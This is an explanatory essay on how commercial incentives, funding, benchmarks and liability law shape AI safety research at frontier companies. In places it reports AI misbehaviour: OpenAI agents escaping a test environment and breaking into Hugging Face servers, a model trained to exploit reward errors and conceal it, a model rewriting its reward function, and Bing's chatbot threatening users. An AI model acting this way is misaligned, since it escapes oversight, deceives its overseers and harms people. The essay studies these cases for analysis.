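The study also describes industry-funded research as increasingly insular. Industry-funded papers cited one another 2 percentage points more than average, but papers with public or charitable funding, and papers with no funding, favoured citing their own group even more. The subjects cited are a stronger hint of company influence. Industry-funded papers drew more on fields that need large amounts of data and computing, while papers with other funding drew more on theory and mathematics. This would fit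 with companies favouring research they can use, though researchers who need expensive computers also have more reason to ask companies for money.

A company can benefit from a paper in ways other than funding. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) sets out a research agenda for protecting AI systems from theft, sabotage and attack. The think tank RAND published a conflict-of-interest statement with it. Three of the twelve authors work for Irregular, a company that tests and audits the security of AI models, and two of them co-founded the company and own shares in it. The agenda recommends standards for this kind of testing, which interviewees and workshop participants ranked second for cost-effectiveness. Irregular's researchers also helped design the interviews and the workshop. Another author co-founded Watertight AI, which makes tools for monitoring AI agents,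 and the agenda recommends frameworks for managing the risks of agents.

RAND gave the full statement to independent reviewers and asked whether the method could have favoured the authors' companies, which is a serious safeguard. The priority ranked most important was a government strategy to deter other countries from stealing or sabotaging AI, which is not among Irregular's services. The recommendations may well be right, and the people who know most about testing AI security often sell that service. But someone who read only the agenda would not know that some authors could profit from its advice. Counting industry funding from acknowledgements might not reveal this either.

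### What companies give their own teams

Most public information about the companies' own safety teams concerns staff and computing power rather than budgets. Budgets would be hard to interpret anyway, because an accountant could reasonably record the cost of RLHF under either safety or product development.

OpenAI made the best-known promise of computing power for safety research in July 2023. It created the Superalignment team to work out how to control AI systems much more capable than people, and pledged 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, spread over four years. Because that amount was fixed, it would become a smaller share of the total as OpenAI bought more chips, so even a fully honoured pledge would not have amounted to a fifth of the company's computing power in 2026.

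The team lasted less than a year. Its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved it. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" (Fortune, 2024) and, in a passage quoted on Lawfare, described the team as "struggling for compute". This is strong evidence, since Leike led the team and computing power is what experiments on large models need most, but he had fallen out with OpenAI and was not a neutral witness.

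OpenAI co-founders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman replied that the company had to keep "elevating our safety work to match the stakes of each new model". According to Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (2024), they also said that delaying a release for safety would be acceptable. Their reply addresses the charge of rushing products to market better than it does the complaint about computing power.

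Fortune (2024) named eight other researchers who had left by August, including the co-founder John Schulman. In October, Miles Brundage, OpenAI's senior adviser on preparing for AGI, left and the AGI Readiness team closed. Brundage wrote, "I think I can be more effective externally", in a post quoted in PC Gamer's *Shifting corporate priorities, Superalignment, and safeguarding humanity*.

Leike and Schulman both left OpenAI for Anthropic, where Leike continued to work on alignment, so OpenAI's loss was not always a loss to the field. Closing a team redirects research only if its members stop doing that research. But Anthropic is also a frontier developer, and researchers who need the most capable models have few employers to choose from. This supports the premise about jobs even where the work itself continues.

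The end of OpenAI's Mission Alignment team in early 2026 is much weaker evidence. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reports that OpenAI moved the team's seven employees to other teams and made its leader, Joshua Achiam, "chief futurist". Platformer describes the team as set up in 2024 to promote OpenAI's mission, although its name suggests technical research and *OpenAI disbands mission alignment team* (Ropek, 2026) quotes a company description about keeping AI systems "safe, trustworthy, and consistently aligned with human values". If the team's main job was to explain OpenAI's mission to staff and the public, closing it removed little or no research on existential risk.

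### Resignations and dismissals in 2026

People who left AI companies in 2026 gave different reasons, and not all of them support the claim that safety research has been redirected. In February Mrinank Sharma, a senior safety researcher at Anthropic, resigned with a letter about "pressures to set aside what matters most". Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI the same week because it was introducing advertisements in ChatGPT, Tech Brew (2026) reported. She objected to a commercial decision, but her concern was what OpenAI might do with its users' confidences, not research on extinction.

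Jacob Coxon, who left Anthropic in September, worked on training models and was not a safety researcher. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, quotes him on Anthropic and OpenAI, the two companies where he had worked: "Neither company is acting responsibly." His resignation was unusual because of how people who stayed responded.

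Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, agreed with Coxon and put the chance that AI would kill all humans within a decade at over 10%. Samuel Marks, who leads another of its safety teams, wrote that companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors. Both still work on the original problem and felt able to say in public that their employer had not solved it. Their statements are evidence that money drives the race to build AI, and that companies still pay people to worry about extinction. According to Nolan, executives at both companies deny that safety and capability inherently conflict, because more powerful models seem to follow users' intentions better most of the time.

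David Robinson, who had led the writing of safety reports for 12 product launches at OpenAI, complained in October that the rush from one launch to the next left too little room for care, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). In an essay for The Atlantic, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026), Robinson argued that releasing products and then fixing the problems "guarantees periodic failures". OpenAI replied that it continues to improve its safety measures. If Robinson is right, launches take up time that safety staff could spend on slower questions, so commercial pressure could plausibly redirect their work without anyone ordering it.

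The case most relevant to who controls safety research is OpenAI's dismissal of three other employees shortly before Robinson's essay appeared. Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni were researchers, and Jasmine Wang managed safety programmes. In July OpenAI had revealed that a group of its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI asked METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, to investigate. Korbak was METR's technical contact at the company, and Balesni also worked on the investigation.

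Balesni was also trying to get several companies to promise to keep their models' reasoning readable to people. Many models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and overseers can check those steps for signs of bad behaviour. Such a promise could be expensive for a company if a less readable design performed better.

Korbak, Wang and Balesni give their version in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter to OpenAI's safety committees. They deny leaking information to the press and say they acted within the norms of their jobs. They write that Balesni removed sensitive details before sharing documents and that senior people at OpenAI supported the work. They also say that Wang had permission to use an executive's email account for recruitment, asked for the access to end when it was no longer needed, and reported that Wang had accidentally opened a sensitive message.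 Korbak said OpenAI told him, though not in writing, that it was dismissing him for how he had communicated with METR. Chan (2026), in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, reported for the Associated Press that Balesni believes the company dismissed them for "prioritizing safety over the near-term interests of OpenAI as a corporation".

OpenAI disputes this. In a public statement included in CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*, it said an investigation found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It also told the Associated Press that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI described a pattern of misconduct and did not connect the dismissals to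 METR or Hugging Face. OpenAI did not disclose the specific violations.

Without those details, an outsider can't tell whether OpenAI was punishing unwelcome safety work, enforcing reasonable rules on confidential information, or both. In any case, the company owned the information the research needed and decided who could share it, which is all the first premise requires. The letter also contains evidence on the other side. The dismissed employees say they could disagree openly until they were fired, and they count the Hugging Face investigation among their proudest achievements. OpenAI had been paying them to do work close to the field's original concerns.

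The three feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as an excuse to stop working with METR, but in November it announced agreements with METR, Goodfire and two other outside assessors in a post called *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The assessors publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

### Donations from AI fortunes

The distinction between charitable and company money may soon matter less, because more of the charitable money will come from people who own shares in AI companies. Anthropic filed confidentially in June 2026 to list its shares, and Nolan reported in September that the listing could value it at close to $2 trillion. Its seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, and Forbes has estimated that each owns just over 1.8% of the company. The pledges therefore cover about a tenth of Anthropic, or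 some $200 billion at that valuation, which is more than 100 times the charitable total for 2026. However, the pledges are not legally binding or limited to safety research, and the value of the shares could fall before anyone sells them.

Some people in the field worry that donors like these will favour technical research that companies find useful and neglect campaigns to slow AI down. The donors' wealth depends on the company's value, at least until they sell. Even after selling, they may avoid funding people who think the donors' life's work was a mistake. This bias could arise without anyone giving improper instructions. People who believed that no company should build frontier AI probably would not have joined Anthropic, so its employees are a selected group. The "industrial selection" that Bak-Coleman and colleagues described in company funding could also happen in private donations.

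Several of today's big funders have AI investments, so there is already some evidence of how such donors behave. When Anthropic announced its first major funding round in May 2021, it named Tallinn as the lead investor, along with Moskovitz, Eric Schmidt (who funds Schmidt Sciences) and the Center for Emerging Risk Research (now called Macroscopic). Tallinn later supported efforts to restrict AI, including speed limits and off-switches, which could reduce the value of any frontier developer. So an investor in an AI company can fund work that would be bad for the investment. But Tallinn had worried about extinction, and paid for research on it, long before Anthropic existed, and an employee who becomes rich at 30 may not have the same commitment.

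Donations from Anthropic's staff will probably increase research on existential risk, given how seriously people such as Hubinger and Marks take that risk. The staff are less likely to give much to groups that want to stop Anthropic. Those groups may rely more on donors with no shares in AI companies, such as the Astralis Foundation, which takes no money from major AI companies or their employees. Hazell has estimated that only 30 to 60 people in the world seriously evaluate AI safety grants, so a few advisers could greatly influence where the new money goes.

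The OpenAI Foundation has a closer tie to a single company than any of these individual donors. It owns about a quarter of OpenAI, a stake worth around $220 billion when investors valued the company at $850 billion, and an OpenAI co-founder, Wojciech Zaremba, runs its work on AI resilience. Three of the four topics in that work are biological defence, cyber defence and the safety of young people, which are worthwhile but don't threaten OpenAI's business. The fourth, the safety of AI models, could include research that embarrasses OpenAI or supports limits on what it builds. But the foundation has no way for safety researchers to apply for money, and by November 2026 it had not published the grants it was finalising in June, so outsiders could not check whether any went to OpenAI's critics.

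## How reputation, regulation and usefulness decide which topics companies study

Money and chips let companies choose research topics, but that alone does not show which topics they choose. The second premise of the redirection claim is that they favour profitable ones. Delaney and colleagues at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, compared three companies' published research with how useful each topic could be to a company's business.

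### What 80 company papers were about

"Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies" covers 80 papers on "safe AI development" that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. It defines the term as building AI that is unlikely to cause large-scale harm through misuse or accidents. The papers came from searches of the companies' websites and a preprint server. The review sorts each paper under the best fit among 11 approaches, a list drawn up beforehand from existing research agendas and consultations with experts.

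| Approach | Aim | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| Enhancing human feedback | Train models on people's judgments, even where people struggle to judge | 31 |
| Mechanistic interpretability | Work out what happens inside a model | 19 |
| Robustness | Make models behave well on unusual or hostile inputs | 10 |
| Safety evaluations | Test for dangerous abilities or tendencies | 9 |
| Power-seeking | Measure and reduce a model's tendency to gather power | 3 |
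| Honest AI | Make models report what they believe | 3 |
| Safety by design | Find kinds of AI that are safer than today's | 2 |
| Unlearning | Remove dangerous knowledge from a model | 2 |
| Model organisms | Build flawed models on purpose to study the flaw | 1 |
| Multi-agent safety | Prevent harm from interactions between AI systems | 0 |
| Control | Limit the damage a misaligned model could do | 0 |

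The top four approaches account for 69 of the 80 papers. The study covered research on large-scale harm that companies chose to publish and left out ordinary work on bias and privacy, so it cannot show whether companies moved from preventing extinction to protecting their brands.

Because companies don't publish everything, Delaney and colleagues also considered three incentives for each approach. Work on a topic might improve a company's reputation with customers, the public or possible recruits. It might help the company comply with regulation, or bring on new regulation. It might also make its products more useful. The same people who had counted the papers judged these incentives in writing, without scores. Knowing that a topic was popular may have made its incentives look stronger to them, so a match between incentives and paper counts is fairly weak evidence. Predictions about later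 research are a fairer test.

### How the incentives apply to three topics

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) helps companies with reputation, regulation and usefulness. It makes a chatbot less likely to insult its users, which protects the company's reputation, and less likely to produce hate speech or criminal advice that a law might prohibit. The largest benefit is to usefulness, because RLHF trains the model to follow instructions.

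But the 31 papers cover very different work. RLHF was ready to use. Debate between AI systems was still speculative, and so was training each new model to imitate a person working with many copies of an older one. These two methods are meant for AI whose work people cannot check unaided, which is much closer to the field's original worry. Delaney and colleagues expected companies to concentrate on the ready techniques, because they bring benefits sooner and more reliably. The number of papers on human feedback could therefore stay the same even if a company stopped studying the harder problem of AI whose work people cannot check unaided.

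The incentives for interpretability are weaker. Few customers notice it, although it impresses the engineers a company wants to hire. Laws that require AI decisions to be explainable would reward a company that understood its models, but better tools might also encourage governments to pass such laws. Understanding a model may help engineers improve it, though nobody can say in advance how. These incentives alone hardly explain why interpretability came second. Delaney and colleagues attribute 12 of the papers to Anthropic and suggest that the company's values and history may explain them. The people Anthropic hired may have mattered as much as its customers. Delaney and colleagues had left values out of their analysis because it was unclear how wanting to reduce risk would affect which topics a company chose.

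All three incentives discourage work on model organisms. News that a company has deliberately built a deceptive AI could alarm people. The results could give governments a reason to regulate, and a record showing that the company knew of dangers might count against it in court. Customers do not ask for this research, and because model organisms are simpler than the best models on sale, experiments on them are less likely to improve a product.

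Incentives can affect the quality of research as well as its subject. Regulators increasingly want companies to show that their models have passed safety evaluations, and a company may prefer to design those evaluations itself. Delaney and colleagues warn that it could design tests that look rigorous but are easy to pass. Paying an outside evaluator solves only part of the problem, because evaluators who set easier tests may get more work. Nine papers on evaluation could therefore reflect real caution or companies preparing to assess their own models.

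### What the companies published afterwards

Delaney and colleagues expected companies to do little research on model organisms, multi-agent safety or safety by design. They were less sure about model organisms, because Anthropic's researchers had pioneered that work and might continue it "even if it seems to be against the incentives".

Anthropic continued this work with *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), in which Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit errors in the system that scored its answers and to conceal that it was doing so. Four teams who had not been told the model's aim tried to discover it, and three succeeded. OpenAI published related work, *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, the same year. Its researchers trained models on wrong answers in narrow subjects, saw them misbehave in unrelated ones, and traced much of the change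 to patterns inside the models.

This counts against the simple theory that companies avoid any research that could embarrass them, but less against a theory that allows incentives to change. By 2025 companies were selling agents that could handle customers' files and write their software, so a hidden aim in a model had become a problem for the product too. OpenAI's result also has an obvious commercial use, since a company needs to know whether bad training data in one subject will worsen a model's behaviour everywhere. And a few prominent papers do not show that the topic gets a large share of any company's staff or computing power.

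The original count of one also depended on how a single paper was classified. Delaney and colleagues use the power-seeking category to discuss an experiment in which a model tried to rewrite its own reward function, but they note that it overlaps with model organisms. Counting the paper under model organisms instead would have raised the count to two.

Delaney and colleagues acknowledged that their count of zero papers on multi-agent safety was misleading. DeepMind had already built Melting Pot, a set of tests for cooperation between AI agents, but the papers on it fell outside the search criteria. Companies have mixed incentives to study multi-agent safety. When several companies' systems cause an accident together, it is hard to know whom to blame, so each company has less reason to prevent it. But customers will want agents that work well with other agents. Google DeepMind researchers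 returned to the subject in *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025), which considers how a group of limited agents might together amount to an AGI.

The third prediction has held up best. Safety by design would mean replacing or greatly changing deep learning, the method of training layered networks on data that underlies all the leading models. None of the three companies has given up deep learning, but commercial incentives are only one possible reason. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has no product to sell, also moved away from agent foundations. Delaney and colleagues quote its explanation that it had become "increasingly pessimistic" about getting significant results in time. They also point to £59 million from a British government agency for AI with mathematical safety guarantees, so part of the area has had funding despite companies' lack of interest.

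### How an alignment method became a product

RLHF, the method behind the largest category, began as alignment research. Paul Christiano first wrote about the idea in 2015 and joined OpenAI full-time in 2017. It addressed the problem in the cleaning robot example, that a machine may follow a badly written goal literally. With RLHF, nobody has to write the goal down. Instead, a person compares two examples of the system's behaviour and says which is better. An algorithm works out a reward that would explain many such choices, and the system learns to earn that reward.

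OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) presented training AI on human preferences as a step towards safe AI. OpenAI did the work with DeepMind's safety team, including Jan Leike and Shane Legg, and DeepMind's own announcement (2017) referred readers to "Concrete Problems in AI Safety". The method was also cheap. In *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues estimated that 5,000 human judgments took about five hours, or roughly $36 of work at the US minimum wage.

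The price mattered because most researchers Christiano spoke to had thought training AI on human judgments was impractical. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (Christiano, 2023), he says he never expected the basic method to be enough, because people find it hard to judge an action's consequences and a system might behave well only until it was powerful enough to stop doing so. He wanted a working version so that researchers could see where it failed and build more ambitious methods, such as debate, on top of it.

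Applying the method to language models took longer than Christiano had planned. A prototype in 2017 was not good enough to develop further. Geoffrey Irving then built a larger team, which finished its first language-model project in 2019. Christiano took over when Irving left for DeepMind, and the team improved the method until it seemed ready for products. Ryan Lowe led the people who put it into products. Christiano left OpenAI at the start of 2021 to return to theory.

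ChatGPT had an estimated 100 million monthly users by January 2023, two months after its release, according to a report by the bank UBS quoted in a comment on Christiano's post.

Researchers developed reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) for alignment reasons, years before it had a mass market, so its history doesn't fit the idea that revenue drew them away from the problem of extinction. Commercial value may better explain why so much work on human feedback followed. Paul Christiano warned his colleagues against a "vague association" between progress on RLHF and progress on alignment, and thought researchers should have to show that each project addressed an important failure.

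### Whether RLHF reduced risk or sped up the race

Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, thinks RLHF did serious harm. In the discussion of Christiano's post, he argued that RLHF was almost the only difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, and that ChatGPT had started an arms race between Google and Microsoft. He estimated the effect at about $10 billion of extra investment in AI. Christiano replied that ChatGPT succeeded mainly because it was a convenient chat assistant that showed the public how good language models had already become. He thought training on examples of good conversations would have worked about as well as RLHF.

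Each side had a little evidence. OpenAI had released a version of its model trained on highly rated answers and a later version trained with RLHF, which Christiano thought was a real but modest improvement. Habryka pointed to Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which threatened users when it launched in early 2023. He believed Microsoft had used the next best method in place of RLHF, and that the result was too unreliable to sell. But his argument relied on another writer's guess about how Microsoft had trained the chatbot.

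Habryka and Christiano disagreed less than it first seemed. Habryka guessed that total investment in AI was between $200 billion and $500 billion a year, which would make $10 billion an increase of 2% to 5%, and Christiano was willing to accept that. Christiano estimated that AGI would have arrived one to four weeks later if OpenAI had never released ChatGPT, while Habryka thought eight to 16 weeks. Both figures are guesses about the effect of ChatGPT as a whole, not just RLHF. Christiano put the effect of his own work at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020 at a few days.

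Christiano and Habryka also disagreed about whether someone else would have developed RLHF anyway. Christiano thought John Schulman's team at OpenAI would have built it or something equally good. Habryka answered that Schulman was partly motivated by safety too, and that the only other leading laboratory with its own RLHF system was Anthropic, which employed many of the same people. If Habryka is right, people worried about AI removed an obstacle to selling it that engineers with purely commercial motives had not removed.

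Christiano argued that work on RLHF was useful because researchers learn more about deep problems once they have fixed the basic ones, and because a safety researcher who warns that RLHF will eventually fail is not very persuasive if nobody has tried it. He also argued that holding back useful methods would only make later progress more sudden. As one of RLHF's inventors, he has an obvious interest in this conclusion, but he conceded that he had expected methods like debate to start working on fairly small models and was wrong by a factor of about 100. Researchers could have waited for others to develop RLHF and worked on something else in the meantime.

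He also thought critics had focused on the wrong thing, and could better argue that safety researchers did harm by helping to train large language models at all.

### Safetywashing

RLHF made models safer in some ways and more useful in others, and a company can easily describe gains in usefulness as gains in safety. Safetywashing means presenting ordinary capability progress or publicity as progress in safety. It is easiest when any model that is generally more capable also scores higher on a safety benchmark, a standard test for comparing models.

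In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) measured how often this happens. They collected 26 chat models' results on 12 tests of general abilities such as reasoning, mathematics and medical knowledge, and combined them into one capability score per model, giving more weight to the tests that best separated strong models from weak ones. This score captured about 71% of the variation in the results. They ranked the models by capability and by their score on each safety benchmark, and calculated how closely the two rankings matched. A correlation of 100% means the rankings are identical, 0% means they are unrelated, and a negative figure means more capable models tend to do worse on the safety benchmark.

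| Benchmark | What earns a higher score | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Answering questions on long texts, used in research on overseeing stronger AI | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 78.7% |
| Human Jailbreaks | Resisting prompts written to get round restrictions | −31.4% |
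| BBQ Ambiguous | Avoiding stereotypes when the facts are unclear | −37.3% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's own opinion | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacking knowledge that could help make biological weapons | −87.5% |

For comparison, the general ability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another. By this measure, TruthfulQA tested general ability at least as much as many tests designed for that purpose. Around half of the safety benchmarks had high correlations.

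A small change in how calibration is scored can greatly change how closely the score tracks accuracy. A model is well calibrated if, for example, it is right on 70% of the answers to which it assigns 70% confidence. Suppose one model is right on 60% of questions and always reports 60% confidence, while another is right on 90% and always reports 90%. Both are perfectly calibrated, but the Brier score, a common measure of calibration in which lower is better, is 0.24 for the first and 0.09 for the second because it also rewards accuracy. Ren and colleagues found a 95.5% correlation between accuracy and the Brier score, but only 20.1% between accuracy and a measure that isolates calibration.

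A safety benchmark that correlates with general capability can still measure something important. A chatbot that gives fewer false answers about medicines will hurt fewer people, whether the improvement came from a safety team or from a larger model. Ren and colleagues accept that capability improves some safety properties, but they advise safety researchers to leave those to others and work on problems that larger models will not solve. This is a reasonable way to set priorities.

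Using correlation to detect safetywashing has a further difficulty. In *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, a post about the same results, the researchers say that training methods should ideally make safety improve along with capability. A method that did this would also produce a high correlation. One reader objected that newer models are more capable but may be safer simply because they have had more safety training. A member of the team agreed that the correlations do not prove a causal link and called them a practical starting point.

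The researchers are probably too harsh on work about overseeing stronger AI, which they largely dismiss as repackaged capability research. They accept that the Brier score may be fine for comparing calibration methods on a single model. QuALITY could likewise be fine for comparing two oversight methods on the same model.

### What this says about the companies

Ren and colleagues suggest three causes of safetywashing. Companies do it for public relations, and people assume that anything from a well-known safety researcher is safety research. Researchers also describe ordinary work as safety to win grants, so charitable money can encourage the practice too.

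Google DeepMind reported scores on one half of BBQ, a test of bias, as a safety measure, although those scores had a 76.8% correlation with capability. That half asks questions that the text answers, and is there mainly for comparison. The other half asks questions that the text does not answer, to see whether a model falls back on stereotypes.

Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, found a similar problem when they ran 56 benchmarks on 53 models. Model rankings by accuracy on BBQ, a bias test, were closer to rankings on reasoning tests than to those on other bias tests. One BBQ question says that Maria and John often go to the gym together, then asks who is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A biased model might answer "John", but so might one that reasons badly. Desai and colleagues report that BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result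 in recent commercial model releases. Companies can therefore report less bias whenever their models get better at reasoning.

That does not prove an intention to mislead, since BBQ is well known and easy to run. Three of the people who exposed the problem work for Microsoft, so a large technology company was paying for research that casts doubt on the industry's safety figures.

Companies also have a wide choice of tests, so a developer that wanted to look safe could report whichever result was most flattering. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, compared benchmarks for AI agents and found that the same models ranked very differently on each. Of the 18 models they could compare on three benchmarks, the small model Llama-3.1-8B was the safest by one measure, completing the least of the harmful tasks it was given. On another benchmark, in which models judged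 records of agents' behaviour, it recognised only 4% of the harmless records as harmless. Wang and colleagues also calculated that a program answering "unsafe" every time would beat five of 21 models on that benchmark's main score.

These studies show that safetywashing is easy and that some companies have reported misleading figures, but not how much research effort companies have moved into safetywashing. Publishing a convenient number may take very little of a safety team's time.

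### Research that companies keep to themselves

Reputation and competition also affect which finished research a company publishes. Delaney and colleagues give several reasons why companies might hold safety research back. A paper on resisting attacks might teach attackers how to succeed. A method that makes models both safer and more capable could help a competitor or a foreign government. Companies may also fear lawsuits, and some researchers don't want to spend time writing a paper.

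Interpretability research is fairly safe to publish and helps with recruitment, so the 19 papers on it may be close to all the finished work. Robustness research is riskier to share, and the ten papers on it probably understate how much companies do. Work on honest AI could make products much more reliable, which gives companies a reason both to do it and to keep it secret. The published record may make companies look less commercially motivated than they are, because the work most valuable to competitors is the most likely to be missing.

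Competition seems to have made companies more secretive. The Financial Times, citing current and former researchers, reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had introduced stricter reviews of its research, including a six-month delay for "strategic" papers on generative AI. One researcher said the company had blocked work that would have shown its Gemini model to be less capable or less safe than competitors' models. The same person described a blocked paper on weaknesses in ChatGPT that managers feared would look like an attack on OpenAI. A person close to Google DeepMind denied that it blocks papers about security weaknesses and said it still publishes hundreds of papers a year.

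## How the threat of lawsuits encourages some research and discourages other research

Liability, the legal responsibility to pay for harm, can affect whether a company does a piece of research and whether it publishes the results. The third premise of the redirection claim is that legal exposure raises the return on work that limits liability. This incentive works best for harms that a court can put a price on and a company can afford. It works badly for larger harms, and the threat of a lawsuit sometimes gives a company a reason not to look for a danger.

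### What a plaintiff has to prove

Suppose a teenager tells a chatbot over several weeks that he wants to die, and the chatbot agrees with him and never suggests that he get help. After his death, his parents sue the developer. They can bring several kinds of claim under American law.

In a negligence claim, the parents have to show that the developer took less care than a reasonable company would have, and that this caused the death. They might argue that other developers monitor conversations for signs of distress and this one did not. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan argues that the law should not shield a developer that failed to use such monitoring when it was readily available. Research on detecting distress therefore reduces a company's legal risk if the company acts on it, but increases that risk if it doesn't.

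A design defect claim concerns the product rather than the company's conduct. In many states the parents have to point to a reasonable alternative design, such as a model that flatters its users less. The developer's own experiments with a safer version could be their best proof that such a design was possible.

In a failure-to-warn claim, the parents argue that the developer knew, or should have known, about a danger, such as safeguards that weaken in long conversations, and did not tell people. A warning is not always enough to avoid liability. Ramakrishnan quotes a Pennsylvania ruling that drug companies breach their duty if they knowingly sell a drug "too harmful to be used by anyone".

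Under strict liability, a developer has to pay for the harm it causes, no matter how careful it was. *Strict liability is gaining traction* (Kahn, 2026) gives the example of a tiger's owner, who in many places is responsible for anyone the tiger hurts.

The type of legal claim matters for research on AI that escapes human control. Ramakrishnan points out that negligence law, unlike product liability, covers damage done elsewhere by an AI model that escapes during internal testing.

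### How liability sets a research budget

If a developer sees a 1% chance that a flaw in its chatbot will cost it $500 million in damages, its expected cost is $5 million. A $2 million research project that halves the chance would cut that expected cost by $2.5 million. That is $500,000 more than the project costs, so even a company that cares only about money should fund it.

Now suppose victims of the same flaw suffered the same harm but would win only one case in five. The expected cost would fall to $1 million, and the $2 million project would save only $500,000, so the company would have no financial reason to fund it. Companies therefore have little legal reason to study harm that is hard to trace to a product, or so small for each person that nobody sues.

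Lawsuits can also harm a company's reputation. Ramakrishnan cites studies that found this risk deters companies more than the money they might have to pay.

### Why the calculation fails for the largest harms

Suppose instead that an AI system has a 0.01% chance of doing $100 trillion of harm. The expected harm is $10 billion, but a developer worth $1 trillion can lose no more than that, so its own expected loss is only $100 million. A $200 million project that halved the risk would reduce the expected harm by $5 billion. It would reduce the developer's expected loss by only $50 million, so on financial grounds the developer should turn it down.

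In the extreme case of human extinction, the threat of lawsuits adds no reason for caution, because nobody would be left to sue. A company's executives still have a strong personal reason to be careful, since they would die too.

The economist Steven Shavell analysed the general problem in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986), long before anyone applied it to AI. He calls people or companies judgment proof if they cannot pay everything they legally owe. Someone with $30,000 will treat an accident that creates a $100,000 liability just like one that creates a $30,000 liability. An electricity company with $100 million might build a nuclear plant that could do billions of dollars of damage, because most of the damage would fall on others.

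In Shavell's model, *x* is the cost of taking care, *p(x)* is the probability of an accident, which falls as care increases, and *L* is the loss if one happens. Society does best when *x + p(x)L* is as small as possible. Under strict liability, a risk-neutral company with assets *y* smaller than *L* minimises *x + p(x)y* instead. It therefore takes too little care, or none if its assets are small enough.

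Ramakrishnan gives an example with three safety programmes. The developer has $5 billion in assets and could cause $200 billion of harm. Shavell's formulas give the totals in the last two columns.

| Programme | Cost | Remaining risk | Total for the company | Total for society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 2% | $100m | $4bn |
| Basic | $10m | 1% | $60m | $2.01bn |
| Advanced | $50m | 0.5% | $75m | $1.05bn |
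| Comprehensive | $200m | 0.1% | $205m | $400m |

Under strict liability the company chooses the basic programme, although the comprehensive one is best for society.

Ramakrishnan argues that negligence gives better incentives here, because a company that took reasonable care might owe nothing. Whether it does depends on which programme a court would accept as reasonable care. If the court would accept the advanced programme, the company would pay $50 million for it rather than face the basic programme's total cost of $60 million. If the court would accept only the comprehensive programme, the company would do better to stay with the basic one and risk bankruptcy, unless it had more than $30 billion in assets. Frontier developers are worth far more than that, but they could also cause far more than $200 billion of harm.

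A company that already expects ruinous damages has less reason to be careful. Ramakrishnan worries that a frontier developer in financial trouble might rush to build more powerful AI, because success could save the company and another disaster would cost it little more.

### Proposals to restore the incentive

Punitive damages are payments on top of compensation, meant to punish or deter. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil proposes using them to make companies pay for catastrophic risk before any catastrophe happens. If an AI agent shut down a power grid for an hour and could easily have done far worse, a court could make the developer pay for the risk it took as well as for the damage.

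In the $100 trillion example, the developer's expected liability is $9.9 billion less than the expected harm. If the chance of a near miss is 10%, punitive damages of $99 billion would make up the difference. If the chance is 1%, the damages would have to be $990 billion, almost everything the company is worth. At 0.1% they would be $9.9 trillion, more than the company could pay. Weil accepts this limit in the discussion of *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk*, saying his scheme deters only large incidents associated with smaller, more likely ones. An AI system that behaved well until nobody could stop it would produce no near misses. Companies might also learn to prevent the small incidents without reducing the large risk.

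Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* describes punitive damages as a well-established legal tool. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024) objects that nobody has used them this way, that doing so might violate the constitutional right to due process, and that juries' awards would be too unpredictable to guide companies.

Compulsory insurance is an older remedy. A company that has to insure against the whole loss pays a premium based on the expected loss, even if it could never pay the damages itself. Shavell showed that this leads to the right amount of care if insurers can see how careful a company is and charge accordingly. If they can't, a fully insured company has no financial reason to take care. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance*, adds that such requirements can shut out companies with few assets.

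*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) proposes liability rules for frontier AI developers based on those for nuclear power. Developers would have strict but limited liability, with compulsory insurance, for events that "cause or easily could have caused catastrophic losses". Trout expects insurers to respond by modelling the risks, monitoring developers and lobbying for stricter regulation.

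No private insurer could pay a $100 trillion claim. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* therefore proposes that governments insure the largest risks and charge developers a fee based on the risk they create. The fees would fund research on reducing those risks, including some research that critics think companies neglect.

### The lawsuits over harm to users

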